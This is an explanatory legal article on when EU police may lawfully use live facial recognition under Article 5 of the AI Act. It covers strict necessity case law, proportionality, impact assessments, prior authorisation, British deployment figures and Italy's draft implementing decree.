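# Police use of real-time facial recognition under the EU AI Act: the necessity and proportionality conditions

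## What the ban covers and what "strictly necessary" means

Live facial recognition uses cameras and matching software to pick out particular people in a crowd as they pass. The software finds each face in the video and turns it into a template, a set of numbers that represents its features. It compares that template with those on a watchlist, the reference database of people the police are looking for, and gives each comparison a similarity score. When a score passes the operator's chosen threshold, an officer gets an alert. A lower threshold catches more of the people on the watchlist but also flags more people who only resemble them. At any threshold, the software has to make a template of every face before it can rule anyone out, so a search for one suspect among 20,000 passengers also processes the biometric data of the other 19,999.

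The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI systems. Article 5(1)(h) bans the police from using live facial recognition in public "unless and in so far as such use is strictly necessary" for one of three objectives: finding certain victims and missing persons, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and tracing people suspected of serious crimes listed in the Act. Even for these objectives, the police need a national law that allows its use.

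### The four elements of the ban

The ban applies only when four elements are present: remote biometric identification, in real time, in a publicly accessible space, for a law enforcement purpose. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that if any one is missing, other rules apply instead. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) has the fullest set of worked examples.

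Remote biometric identification means using an AI system to identify people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. This includes ceiling cameras that search the crowd in a metro station for known faces, but not a metro gate that accepts a face as a ticket, because the passenger deliberately walks up to the sensor. A passport e-gate is also excluded, because it compares one face with one document to verify the traveller's identity. Cameras announced by a sign still count as remote, because the European Commission requires people to step actively and consciously in front of the device. A police body camera that scans a demonstration of hundreds therefore counts too, even if the officer is standing in the middle of it. The definition also covers systems that use gait or voice, and following a suspect from camera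 to camera to see which way he runs.

Facial recognition is real-time when capture, comparison and identification all happen instantly or without significant delay. Screening everyone who walks into a concert is real-time use. Running the software on a recording after the concert to find out who started a fight is retrospective use, which the ban does not cover. The same equipment can often do both, so the distinction depends on the delay, but the Act gives no figure in seconds or minutes. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a delay is significant at least once the person has probably left the place. On that rule, a search of footage ten minutes old would probably be real-time in a stadium during a match and retrospective on a metro platform. The Commission leaves open whether an officer breaches the ban by secretly photographing someone with a phone and immediately running the picture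 against a database, which may be a breach depending on the circumstances.

A publicly accessible space is any physical place open to an undetermined number of people, regardless of who owns it or whether entry has conditions. The definition includes a concert hall that sells tickets but normally excludes an office that staff enter with a badge. It also excludes online platforms, prisons and border controls. It can cover only part of a building, such as the shops and halls of an airport but not the passport control area. It can also cover a park for only part of the day, if the park belongs to a gated estate that opens it to the public during those hours.

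Whether a use counts as law enforcement depends on the task, not on who performs it. Law enforcement covers preventing, investigating and prosecuting crime, carrying out sentences, and protecting against threats to public security. A transport company that runs live facial recognition at the request of the police, under their instructions and supervision, therefore falls under the ban, but a bank that looks for fraudsters on its own behalf does not. In some Member States, the search for a vulnerable missing person, with no suspicion of a crime, is an administrative matter, and the Commission then applies the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) instead of the Article 5 ban.

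The guidelines list a fifth condition, that somebody must use the system. Most bans in Article 5 also cover putting the product on the market, but this one covers only use. A company may develop and sell live facial recognition, and a police force may buy and install it, but the force breaches the ban only when it uses the system. The Act's rules for high-risk AI apply to selling such a system and to retrospective use by police, which has additional safeguards in Article 26(10). A shop or bank acting for itself must satisfy Article 9 of the GDPR, which generally forbids processing biometric data to identify people, with listed exceptions. Systems used exclusively for national security or defence are outside the Act, though Pingen (2025), in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, reports that the Commission wants that exclusion read narrowly.

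### Why the Act singles out live use

Recital 32, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles, gives the reasons for the ban. Live identification may affect the private life of a large part of the population. It may make people feel constantly watched and so deter them from assembling or exercising other rights. Technical errors can produce biased results, particularly by age, ethnicity, race, sex or disability. The results are also immediate, which leaves little opportunity to check or correct them before an officer acts.

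Better software weakens the argument from biased errors, and requiring officers to check each alert weakens the argument from haste, but neither reduces the intrusion or the deterrent effect. Even a system that made no mistakes would scan everyone at a demonstration, and people who knew this might stay at home. Of the reasons listed, only the immediacy of the result clearly separates live from retrospective use, which is one source of the criticism that the Act is too lenient towards retrospective use.

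Recital 33 identifies the cases in which the legislature considered that a substantial public interest outweighs these risks. Under the recital, the law must list those cases exhaustively, define them narrowly and allow use only where strictly necessary. Much of Article 5's effect depends on the term "strictly necessary", whose meaning comes from older law.

### From the Charter to strict necessity

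Scanning a face interferes with rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, chiefly respect for private life (Article 7) and data protection (Article 8). Under Article 52(1) of the Charter, any such interference has to meet five conditions:

1. It has a basis in law.
2. It respects the essence of the right. A measure that left the right with no content would fail here, however good its purpose.
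3. It pursues an aim of general interest that the Union recognises, such as fighting serious crime, or protects the rights of others.
4. It is necessary for that aim.
5. It is proportionate, meaning that the benefit outweighs the harm to rights.

The leading judgment on how these conditions apply to police biometrics is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Ministerstvo na vatreshnite raboti* (2023), case C-205/21. On the first condition, the Court held that the legal basis must define the interference clearly and precisely enough for judges and the people affected to determine when and for what purposes the police may process the data. On the fourth, it held that a measure is not necessary if means that restrict rights less could reasonably achieve the aim just as effectively.

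Police use of biometric data must meet a stricter test than ordinary necessity. Article 10 of the Law Enforcement Directive, Directive (EU) 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for police, permits them to process such data to identify a person "only where strictly necessary" and with appropriate safeguards. In addition, a law must authorise the processing, the processing must protect somebody's vital interests, or the person must have manifestly made the data public.

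In C-205/21, Bulgarian prosecutors accused a woman, V.S., of belonging to a criminal group that evaded value added tax. The police wanted her fingerprints, photograph and DNA for their records, and when she refused, they asked a court to compel her. Bulgarian law required such a record of everyone accused of an intentional offence subject to public prosecution. That category covers most offences in the Bulgarian code. *Ministerstvo na vatreshnite raboti* (2024), the Court of Justice of the EU's follow-up judgment in the same dispute, explains that the vast majority are intentional and almost all involve public prosecution.

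The Court held that collection on this scale is in principle contrary to Article 10. It reasoned from the wording. "Only" means that processing can be necessary in a limited number of cases, and "strictly" (the French text has *absolue*) means that judges must assess the necessity with particular rigour. The drafting history pointed the same way, because the original proposal of 2012 lacked the phrase and the legislature added it later. The Court of Justice of the EU then spelled out what the rigour consists of:

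- The police must define their purpose precisely enough for someone to test the necessity against it. "Combating crime" would presumably not do.
- They must satisfy themselves that less sensitive data would not serve. The Court told the Sofia judge to check whether V.S.'s ordinary civil status details were enough.
- The aim must be important enough, which depends on the seriousness of the offence or threat and on the circumstances of the case.
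- The authority has to verify all this and be able to demonstrate it. A formal accusation does not create a presumption that biometrics are strictly necessary.

The importance of the aim usually comes up under proportionality, at the end of the Charter test. By considering it earlier, under strict necessity, the Court made that step partly a weighing exercise. For biometric data, the two steps are therefore less separate than they appear in the list of five conditions.

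The Court has since applied the same approach to suspects who have not been formally accused. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-371/24* (2026) concerned HW, who was detained in Paris in 2020 for organising a demonstration without prior notice and refused to give identification data in police custody. The operative part of the ruling, reproduced by IE-Forum (2026), bars a state from systematically collecting every suspect's biometric data unless its law defines specific and concrete purposes and the police assess strict necessity in each case. The police must also give clear reasons. If they do not, the state cannot punish the suspect for refusing.

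Both cases involved people whom the authorities already suspected of an offence, so applying them to a crowd requires a small inference. If an accusation does not by itself justify taking one woman's fingerprints, walking through a station is even weaker grounds for scanning someone's face. A well-run live system deletes a passer-by's template within seconds, whereas a police record may last for years. That makes the interference less severe for each person, but the police still have to show that they needed the scan.

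Suppose the police are looking for a man suspected of murder and believe he will pass through the central station. A live camera there is *useful* if it makes finding him quicker or cheaper. It is *necessary* if no less intrusive method would work as well, so it is not necessary if tracing his phone would find him just as reliably. To show that it is *strictly necessary*, the police must show that the phone trace has failed or cannot work for this man, and that officers with his photograph at the exits would miss him. A general claim that cameras do better than patrols in busy stations is not enough. The police must also limit the scan to that station, to the hours when they expect him, and to a watchlist containing only his face rather than the whole file of wanted persons. The question of necessity would not arise if he were a shoplifter, because the European Commission treats live identification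 of a shoplifter as prohibited on the ground that it serves none of the three objectives.

Under recital 38, the AI Act's rules on live identification by police in public apply as *lex specialis*, the more specific law that displaces the general one, and govern such use exhaustively. A police force that cannot bring its plan within Article 5 therefore cannot rely on the grounds in Article 10 of the directive instead. The recital adds that the Act is not meant to provide the legal basis for the processing, which has to come from national law. The rest of the directive continues to apply, including its rules on data minimisation. The Act does not expressly settle whether the Court's case law on "strictly necessary" applies to the same words in Article 5. It would be strange if the case law did not apply, since the Act would then protect passers-by less than the directive protects suspects in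 a police station. The Future of Privacy Forum also sees Article 5 as following the logic of Article 10.

### The law in December 2026

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The Commission approved its draft guidelines two days later, and they were released in all official EU languages on 29 July 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The final version is reportedly numbered C(2025) 5052. The guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a police force that follows the guidelines fully could still lose in court.

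*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, kept the ban in Article 5(1)(h) and the conditions in Article 5(2) to (7) as the legislature adopted them in 2024. It changed Article 5 only by adding bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and two paragraphs defining the scope of those new bans.

The amendment matters more for retrospective use. It postponed the high-risk rules for biometric systems, including the safeguards in Article 26(10), from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems meant for public authorities and already on the market by then, the deadline is 2 August 2030, unless their design changes significantly in the meantime. The high-risk rules that apply to permitted live use in addition to Article 5 are delayed too. Until the high-risk rules apply, a police force that searches recorded footage for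 a face must still comply with the Law Enforcement Directive and the national law that implements it, including the strict necessity requirement.

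## Assessing whether a planned use is necessary and proportionate

The assessment starts with the purpose of the search, because even a brief search for one suspect in a small area can breach the ban. The European Commission gives the example of police investigating a series of burglaries in one neighbourhood. They make a facial composite from witness descriptions, select pictures of people who resemble it from a custody database, and run live facial recognition at several spots over a weekend. The plan is unlawful because burglary is not one of the offences for which the Act permits a live search.

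### Fitting the case to an objective

The first objective in Article 5(1)(h) is the targeted search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and the search for missing persons (text in Mishcon de Reya, *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*). If there are concrete signs that a kidnapper is moving a child by car, the police may use real-time facial recognition to search for that child within a set area and period. Searches for missing adults are harder to justify, because adults have a right to disappear. The European Commission lists circumstances that could justify one, such as a suicide note, a mental illness or a departure without belongings.

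The second objective is to prevent either of two kinds of threat. The first, a threat to life or physical safety, must be specific, substantial and imminent. The Commission takes "specific" to mean concrete rather than hypothetical, "substantial" to mean a risk of serious injury, and "imminent" to mean that the harm could happen at any moment. A tip-off that a former student is about to attack his old university, with details of his weapons, meets all three conditions. The threat need not be deliberate, and it can include a breakdown of critical infrastructure that endangers lives, though after an accident the police would probably have no particular person to look for.

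For police to use real-time facial recognition to prevent a terrorist attack, the threat must be genuine and either present or foreseeable, but the attack need not be imminent. The legislature adapted this test from the Court of Justice's case law on data retention, and it requires "sufficiently concrete circumstances". National alert systems differ (the Netherlands has five levels and France three), but the European Commission treats the test as a concept of EU law with its own meaning. A raised national alert level is therefore not enough to permit the use, and the police still need signs of a particular attack.

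The third objective is to locate or identify someone suspected of an offence in Annex II, in order to investigate, prosecute or carry out a sentence. Springlex's *Annex II List of criminal offences referred to in Article 5(1)* (2024) reproduces the sixteen entries, which fall into five rough groups:

- Violence: murder and grievous bodily injury, rape, kidnapping and hostage-taking, and organised or armed robbery.
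- Exploitation: human trafficking, sexual exploitation of children and child pornography, and the illicit trade in human organs or tissue.
- Trafficking in dangerous goods: drugs, weapons and explosives, and nuclear or radioactive materials.
- Attacks on states and the public: terrorism, sabotage, the seizure of aircraft or ships, and crimes within the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court.
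- Environmental crime, and participation in a criminal organisation involved in any of the other offences.

The legislature based the list in Annex II on the 32 offences in the EU's law on the European arrest warrant, but left out some, including fraud and corruption. The offence must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned, so the exception varies between countries. If one state punishes the dumping of toxic waste with up to five years in prison and its neighbour with up to three, only police in the first may be able to search a station for a suspected dumper. A national parliament can bring a listed offence within the exception by raising its maximum sentence, but it cannot add offences to the list. The Future of Privacy Forum expects practice to diverge significantly because of these differences in sentencing.

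The four-year threshold depends on the maximum sentence in the statute, not the sentence the suspect is likely to receive. A small-time drug dealer meets it wherever the maximum sentence for dealing is four years or more. According to Recital 33, live identification could be necessary and proportionate "to highly varying degrees" for the different offences, so the police must still weigh the individual case.

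### Weighing the harm on each side

Article 5(2) requires the police to consider the seriousness, probability and scale of both the harm that would result "if the system were not used" and the consequences its use would have for the rights of everyone concerned.

The first half of the test, as worded, requires a comparison with what would happen without facial recognition. If detectives expect to arrest a murder suspect at his home on Friday, the relevant harm is what he might do before then and the chance that he escapes altogether, not the murder he has already committed. The European Commission includes harm to society and to law enforcement, so a killer's escape from trial counts even if he is unlikely to kill again. The police must also check for less intrusive methods, because if the planned use is not strictly necessary, there is no need to assess whether it is proportionate.

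On the other side are the effects on the target, the other people on the watchlist and everyone who passes the cameras. Scale covers how many people are affected and who they are, including whether they are children or belong to marginalised groups. Location affects seriousness, since a camera outside a clinic or a place of worship can reveal more about a person than one on a motorway bridge. The probabilities also differ, because the benefit depends on the suspect turning up and the software recognising him, while passers-by are certain to be scanned.

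The Act has no formula for weighing the number of scans against the chance of an arrest. In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that the use of facial recognition against a protester was disproportionate because there was no risk to public order or transport safety. A search for an armed man who has announced an attack is clearly proportionate. Other cases are harder to judge. For example, two careful police forces could disagree about whether to scan a busy station for a suspect in a three-year-old armed robbery who may pass through this month.

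### One target, and limits of place, time and persons

Under Article 5(2), the police may use the system "only to confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual". The European Commission applies this to the example of a city festival where police put cameras at the entrances and compare visitors with a watchlist of people wanted for drug trafficking and sexual offences. Even though drug trafficking is listed in Annex II, the police may not scan a crowd in the hope that somebody wanted will walk by. They may be able to scan the crowd if they have a photograph of a specific man wanted for drug trafficking and reasons to believe he will attend.

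The Commission reads "confirm the identity" more loosely than the words suggest. In its view, the phrase can include finding out where the person is, and in terrorism cases and criminal investigations the police need not know the person's identity beforehand. If they have factual indications that a terrorist group plans an attack at a particular time and place, they may build a watchlist of the group's members and use it to identify the attacker.

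The Act's text contains no exception to the single-target rule for terrorist attacks, although the Future of Privacy Forum describes one. Article 5(2) applies the same words to all three objectives. The Commission's reading has some support because the second objective is about stopping a threat and does not mention a particular person. The police also arguably target each member of the group specifically. However, the text refers to "the" individual, in the singular, and a list of a group's members may include many people who have no part in the plan. A court could reject the Commission's reading, and a longer list makes that more likely.

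In another of the Commission's examples, police use live facial recognition to find a man with a knife who is running around a park shouting extremist slogans. The example has a practical gap, because the software can find him only if it has a picture of his face to compare with those in the park. Officers would first need to get one, perhaps from a witness's phone.

The police must also limit the search by area, period and persons. The area needs a clear boundary based on objective and non-discriminatory factors, and should not normally cover a whole city. It can still be quite wide. After an attack on a Christmas market, for example, the European Commission accepts cameras at the nearby station and at the destinations of trains that left shortly afterwards. The period must follow from the indications that prompted the search, though the police may seek an extension. The limit on persons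 covers only whom the police may look for, so the cameras can still scan other people.

### The impact assessment and registration

Before the first use, the police force must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment. If a contractor or transport company runs the cameras, it has to supply information, but the force remains responsible. As the European Commission explains the requirements of Article 27, the document covers:

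- the purpose, legal basis and technology, and where the images in the watchlist come from;
- the intended period and frequency of use;
- the people affected, with separate entries for targets, others on the watchlist and people in the search area;
- the risks to their rights, the system's accuracy, and whether less intrusive means exist;
- how trained staff will check and interpret the results;
- what the force will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

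Article 27 of the Law Enforcement Directive already requires the police to carry out a data protection impact assessment. It covers risks from processing personal data, such as how long the force keeps templates and who can see them. The fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 of the AI Act adds effects that good data handling does not remove, such as deterring people from joining demonstrations. It should complement the data protection assessment without repeating it.

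The Commission expects a police force to write its fundamental rights impact assessment in general terms before putting the system into service. This assessment can show that the force has a sound procedure, but not that a particular search is strictly necessary. The force gives the facts of each search in its request for prior authorisation, which a court or independent authority then assesses in a second review.

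The Commission also has to provide a template for the assessment. It had not published one when the Future of Privacy Forum wrote its analysis, though the organisation expected it within the year. Police must still carry out the assessment without a template, because the Commission's guidelines tell them to follow Article 27 in the meantime. The Commission wrote that guidance for a period due to end in August 2026, but the legislature has since postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, so the interim arrangement presumably lasts until then.

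The force must also register the system in a secure, non-public section of an EU database, so the public cannot use the entry to find out where the police have live facial recognition. In an emergency, the police may start using the system first and register it as soon as possible afterwards. The European Commission suggests that registering within 24 hours might be reasonable in the case of an active shooter. Article 5(2) contains no such exception for the impact assessment, so a force that has not completed one before the emergency cannot lawfully switch the system on.

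### A hypothetical example

Suppose 40,000 people pass the cameras in a station each day, and the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. With 100 faces on the watchlist, it makes 4 million comparisons a day and produces about 4 false alerts. If one listed person passes each day and the software has an 80% chance of detecting them, it also produces 0.8 correct alerts a day on average, so about 17% of alerts (0.8 out of 4.8) are correct.

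If the police cut the watchlist to that one man, they can expect 0.04 false alerts a day, and about 95% of alerts will be correct, assuming he comes. If they are acting on a hunch and there is only a 1% chance that he comes, the share of correct alerts falls to 17%, even with a single face on the list.

| Watchlist and period | Chance that a listed person passes | People scanned | False alerts | Correct alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
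|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 faces, all day | 100% | 40,000 | 4 | 0.8 | 17% |
| 1 face, all day | 100% | 40,000 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 95% |
| 1 face, all day | 1% | 40,000 | 0.04 | 0.008 | 17% |
| 1 face, three hours | 100% | 8,000 | 0.008 | 0.8 | 99% |

A shorter watchlist and better intelligence make alerts more reliable, but the system still scans 40,000 people. Only tighter limits on time and place reduce that number. In the last row, the police know that the man will take a train between six and nine in the morning, so they scan only the 8,000 people who pass during those hours.

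### What British deployments show

British police forces publish results from live deployments, which show how the technology performs on real streets. The AI Act does not bind these forces. London's Metropolitan Police compares crowds with broad watchlists of people wanted by the police or courts and offenders subject to court conditions, and Article 5 would forbid most such use.

The Metropolitan Police reports in *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) that it scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025, received 10 false alerts and made 962 arrests. None of the arrests followed from a false alert. Officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. The force reports a false alert rate of 0.0003%, or about three per million faces. At that rate, the station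 in the example would have one false alert a week instead of four a day.

That rate is a share of all faces scanned. The share of alerts that are wrong would matter more to someone an officer stops. With 10 false alerts and 962 arrests, that share was at most about 1%, assuming each arrest came from a separate correct alert.

The two measures can diverge widely, as a British Transport Police trial at London railway stations shows. By June 2026 the force had scanned over 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). That is again about three false alerts per million faces, but the only alert was wrong. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by September the total had passed 500,000 faces at a cost of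 about £320,000, still with one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition. The trial is meant to test the technology in a railway setting, and the force has extended it to November and into Underground stations, according to the British Transport Police's *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*. The software produced false alerts about as rarely as in the Metropolitan Police's deployments, but it found nobody, perhaps because few people on the watchlist came past. A force therefore cannot assume that results from one place will hold in another.

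Accuracy claims based on few alerts also warrant caution. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that Sussex Police described the technology as "100 percent" accurate after all 61 alerts from 180,000 faces were correct. At the Metropolitan Police's false alert rate, that many faces would produce only about 0.6 false alerts on average, so having none is unremarkable.

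Eight of the ten people in the Metropolitan Police's false alerts were black. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Statistical significance here depends partly on the proportion of passers-by who were black. If it was half, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about once in 18 times; if it was a quarter, about once in 2,400. The watchlist also matters, because the more black faces it contains, the more chances a black passer-by has of resembling one. An impact assessment should therefore record the proportion of black people both among passers-by and on the watchlist, along with the software's laboratory test results.

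The strongest claims about effectiveness come from Croydon in south London, where the Metropolitan Police used cameras fixed to lampposts and buildings from October 2025 to March 2026. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and officers made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same period a year earlier, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of the cameras from other changes. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports that the arrests took place in 24 operations. One arrest every 35 minutes implies only about 100 hours of scanning in six months. The cameras may have deterred some crime while they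 were off, but the figures do not show how much.

These figures don't establish strict necessity, because they don't show how many of the same people officers would have found by spending the same hours on less intrusive methods, such as home visits, phone traces or patrols with photographs. The Metropolitan Police argues that the people it arrested might otherwise have stayed at large and taken up more officer time. Its strongest case is a man the courts had wanted since 2015 for harassing a woman, whom the cameras picked out at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2025. Ordinary methods had not found him in ten years, but that may be only because nobody had looked very hard. The totals also leave out people on the watchlist whom the software missed, so they can't be used to check the 80% detection rate in the example.

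A force could fairly compare live facial recognition with conventional searches by randomly assigning similar wanted people to one method or the other, with equal staff time for each. Until someone does this, the British figures support the claims that modern systems rarely raise false alerts and that they lead to arrests in some places, but they do not establish that facial recognition is necessary for a particular search.

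### Where assessments fail

A common failure is to rely on a generic threat, such as crime in the city centre or the general danger of large events. The European Commission gives the example of police using real-time facial recognition from a van outside a football stadium during a European Championship match. The watchlist mixes suspects in serious crimes with suspected fraudsters and burglars, people of interest to intelligence services, and vulnerable people with mental health problems. A live search might be justified for some of them individually, but the use is unlawful because the police have no information that any of them will attend.

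The police may not run real-time facial recognition for an open-ended period, even where the cameras are permanent. If a force cannot say when the search should end, it probably has no concrete indication of when the suspect will appear.

The Future of Privacy Forum stresses that the impact assessment cannot be written afterwards to justify a deployment the police had already decided on. The same objection applies when software makes the decision. In another of the Commission's stadium examples, an emotion recognition system detects possible aggression among fans and immediately starts live facial recognition to look for known hooligans. The Commission considers this unlawful, particularly because the system itself decides that identification is necessary.

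## Getting authorisation and acting on a match

Police may use live facial recognition only if national law allows it, even when they have a concrete case, a short watchlist and a completed impact assessment. Article 5(5) of the AI Act lets each Member State decide whether to permit live use for all three objectives, some of them or none, and a state may add stricter conditions. A parliament could, for example, allow searches for kidnapped children but not for suspects. The law must specify the objectives and offences it covers and set rules for requesting, granting and supervising authorisations. The state must notify the Commission of those rules within 30 days of adopting them.

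Police may not use live facial recognition at all in a state that has passed no law allowing it. Italy had no such law until 30 September 2026, when Legislative Decree 160 took effect. In 2021 its data protection authority, the Garante, had rejected the Interior Ministry's planned live system, SARI Real Time, because no law provided for it. Hungary extended police facial recognition to petty offences in 2025, which critics regard as a breach of Article 5. Denmark, and to some extent Ireland, have opt-outs from EU police and justice law that exempt them from the Act's rules on live identification (recitals 40 and 41).

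### The request and the decision

Article 5(3) requires a judicial authority, or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding, to authorise each use in advance. The police must give reasons for their request. For the murder suspect expected at the central station, they would name him, attach the photograph they plan to use, state the place and hours of the search, and explain why less intrusive methods would not find him.

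The authority may approve the search only if it is satisfied, from "objective evidence or clear indications", that the search is necessary and proportionate. It must also check that the search is limited to the time, place and persons strictly necessary. Clear indications are enough, so the police do not have to prove that the man will come. An intercepted message in which he arranges to catch the 7.40 train would probably qualify, but an officer's experience that fugitives often travel by rail would not. *Recital 35*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, describes the authorisation as "express and specific", which seems to rule out a single approval for all of a football club's home matches.

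The authority hears only from the police, because nobody represents the passengers and the police can hardly warn the suspect. Much of their protection therefore depends on how closely the authority questions the request. EU law may not require the authority to give detailed written reasons. In *HYA* (2023, case C-349/21), which concerned Bulgarian wiretaps, the Court of Justice accepted authorisations in standard wording, provided that a reader could easily infer the precise reasons by comparing the authorisation with the application. If the same rule applies to facial recognition, a judge could approve a search in a few template sentences, but only if the request was detailed.

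### Starting without authorisation

In an urgent case the police may start first and request authorisation afterwards, without undue delay and within 24 hours. Recital 35 limits this route to situations where getting authorisation first is "effectively and objectively impossible", such as when a man is running through a park with a knife. A demonstration announced three weeks earlier would not qualify, even if the police did not remember to apply until that morning. Police who start without authorisation must keep the use to the absolute minimum and explain why they could not apply sooner.

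If the authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the data, results and outputs of the search. Under the recital, they may keep input they acquired lawfully under another law, such as a custody photograph of the suspect. Deletion is a limited remedy, because an officer who has learned from an alert that the man boarded the 7.40 will still know it, and national law largely determines whether a court may use evidence the police found as a result.

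The Act also sets no deadline for the authority's decision. A three-hour search will often end before the authority rules on it, so a refusal can lead to the data being deleted but comes too late to prevent the scanning.

### After an alert

An alert can be wrong, and Article 5(3) forbids any decision with an adverse legal effect on a person that relies solely on the system's output. An arrest clearly has such an effect. A short stop to check someone's papers may not, in which case an officer could stop a passer-by based on the alert alone. The word "solely" also leaves room for very light checks, because an officer who glances at two pictures and confirms the match has added some human judgement, though perhaps very little.

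Article 14(5) is stricter. It covers any "action or decision" based on the identification, which would include the stop, and requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to verify the match separately. In the earlier station example, a 100-face watchlist produced four false alerts a day. If one reviewer wrongly accepted a fifth of them, officers would approach an average of 0.8 innocent people a day. A second reviewer with the same error rate would reduce that to 0.16 if the two made their mistakes independently. In practice, both would see the same pair of similar faces, so the true figure would probably lie between 0.16 and 0.8.

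EU or national law can exempt law enforcement from the two-person check where it considers the requirement disproportionate. The case for an exemption is strongest when police must act immediately, such as when an armed man is walking towards a crowd, and much weaker in a two-week search for a fugitive. The check is not compulsory before December 2027 in any case, because Article 14, which requires it, is among the postponed high-risk rules.

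After each use, the police must notify the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act's product rules, and the data protection authority. These may be the same body, because Article 74(8) gives market surveillance of police biometrics to the data protection authority or to another authority with equivalent independence. The authorities report to the Commission every year, and the Commission publishes an annual report based on the combined figures.

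The annual reports will probably be the public's main official source, since the register of police systems is not open to them. The Act requires the national reports to give the number of authorisation decisions and their outcomes. It does not expressly require the number of faces scanned or the number of false alerts, both of which the Metropolitan Police publishes for its own deployments. The refusal rate will be hard to interpret on its own, because a very low rate could mean either that the police send only strong requests or that judges approve whatever they receive.

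### When an authoriser is independent

The leading case on independence is *Prokuratuur* (2021, case C-746/18). An Estonian court had convicted H.K. of theft and other offences, based partly on phone data that the public prosecutor's office had allowed investigators to obtain. The Court of Justice held that a court or an independent administrative body must review such access beforehand, and that a prosecutor's office does not qualify if it directs the investigation and may later bring the prosecution.

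The Court required the reviewer to be a third party in relation to whoever requests the data, to take no part in the investigation and to be neutral between the parties. It found that Estonian prosecutors did not meet this requirement, because a prosecutor who takes a case to trial is a party to it. This was so even though Estonian law obliged them to look for evidence in the suspect's favour and to act only according to the law and their own convictions. In urgent cases, the Court accepted a review after the data has been accessed, if it takes place within a short time.

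Governments could argue that they may let prosecutors authorise live facial recognition if those prosecutors are independent of the government, because Article 5(3) refers to a "judicial authority" where *Prokuratuur* refers to a court. In European arrest warrant cases, the Court has accepted some prosecutors as judicial authorities. In *OG and PI* (2019, joined cases C-508/18 and C-82/19 PPU), it excluded German prosecutors because ministers could give them instructions, which implied that prosecutors free from such instructions could qualify.

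*Prokuratuur* probably applies here too. The Court based its requirement on the Charter rights to private life and data protection, and live facial recognition interferes with both for far more people than a request for one suspect's phone records does. The arrest warrant cases concern cooperation between states, where the main worry is political interference, whereas the worry with surveillance is that the person who wants the result also decides whether to allow the search. It would also be odd for the Act to require an administrative authority to be independent but accept a judicial one with a stake in the case.

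### Italy's two routes

Italy's government sent a draft decree to Parliament on 24 June 2026. The lower house printed the full text as *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (Camera dei deputati, 2026). The draft allows live facial recognition for all three of the Act's objectives and accepts every offence in Annex II that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. It sets out two procedures for using live facial recognition, with different authorisers.

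| June draft | Preventing threats; finding missing persons and victims (Article 8) | Criminal proceedings (new Article 359-ter of the code of criminal procedure) |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies | Provincial police chief or commander, or head of a central police service | Prosecutor |
| Who authorises | Chief prosecutor in the district capital | Judge for preliminary investigations |
| Maximum period | 15 days, renewable | 15 days, renewable |
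| Who may start an urgent search | Police, after telling the prosecutor, if only orally | Prosecutor, or police officers if they cannot wait for one |
| Deadline for the request | 24 hours | 12 hours from police to prosecutor; 24 hours to the judge |
| Deadline for the decision | A further 24 hours | A further 48 hours |

Article 359-ter covers suspects, fugitives, and victims whom investigators are looking for in a case. It allows an urgent search to run for up to 72 hours before a judge rules. Under Article 8 the limit is 48 hours, but no judge is involved at any point.

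Neither procedure limits the number of renewals, so a search could continue for months in 15-day steps. Article 8 requires the police to state the purpose, duration, area, people, databases and technology in their request. It does not require them to explain why less intrusive methods would fail, which is the core of strict necessity. However, the draft makes authorisation conditional on the assessment in Article 5(2) of the Act, and the Act's test applies directly. Still, Italian law is more explicit about ordinary wiretaps, which a judge may normally authorise only if they are absolutely indispensable for continuing the investigation.

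The watchlist may contain only people relevant to the search, but the police need not know their names. The police may take the images from their own databases, other public bodies' databases they can access, or lawfully acquired footage. Article 8 excludes databases built by untargeted scraping, the mass collection of faces from the internet or CCTV. The article also allows searches for people who are "identifiable" in relation to a threat, which is closer to the Commission's loose reading of the single-target rule than to the Act's wording.

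The prosecutor's role in Article 8 is the draft's most vulnerable point. Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary and take no orders from ministers, so they would pass the test in the arrest warrant cases. But *Prokuratuur* requires more than independent status. Italy accepted this for phone records in 2021, when it responded to the judgment by transferring the power to authorise access from prosecutors to judges.

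The government has a reasonable defence. Article 8 applies before any prosecution, and the police make the request, so the prosecutor is not approving his own application. Italian prosecutors already authorise preventive wiretaps, and Article 8 adopts the wiretap rule that results may guide an investigation but cannot be used as evidence at trial. When police are searching for a missing pensioner, the prosecutor is not prosecuting anyone, and *Prokuratuur* poses little difficulty.

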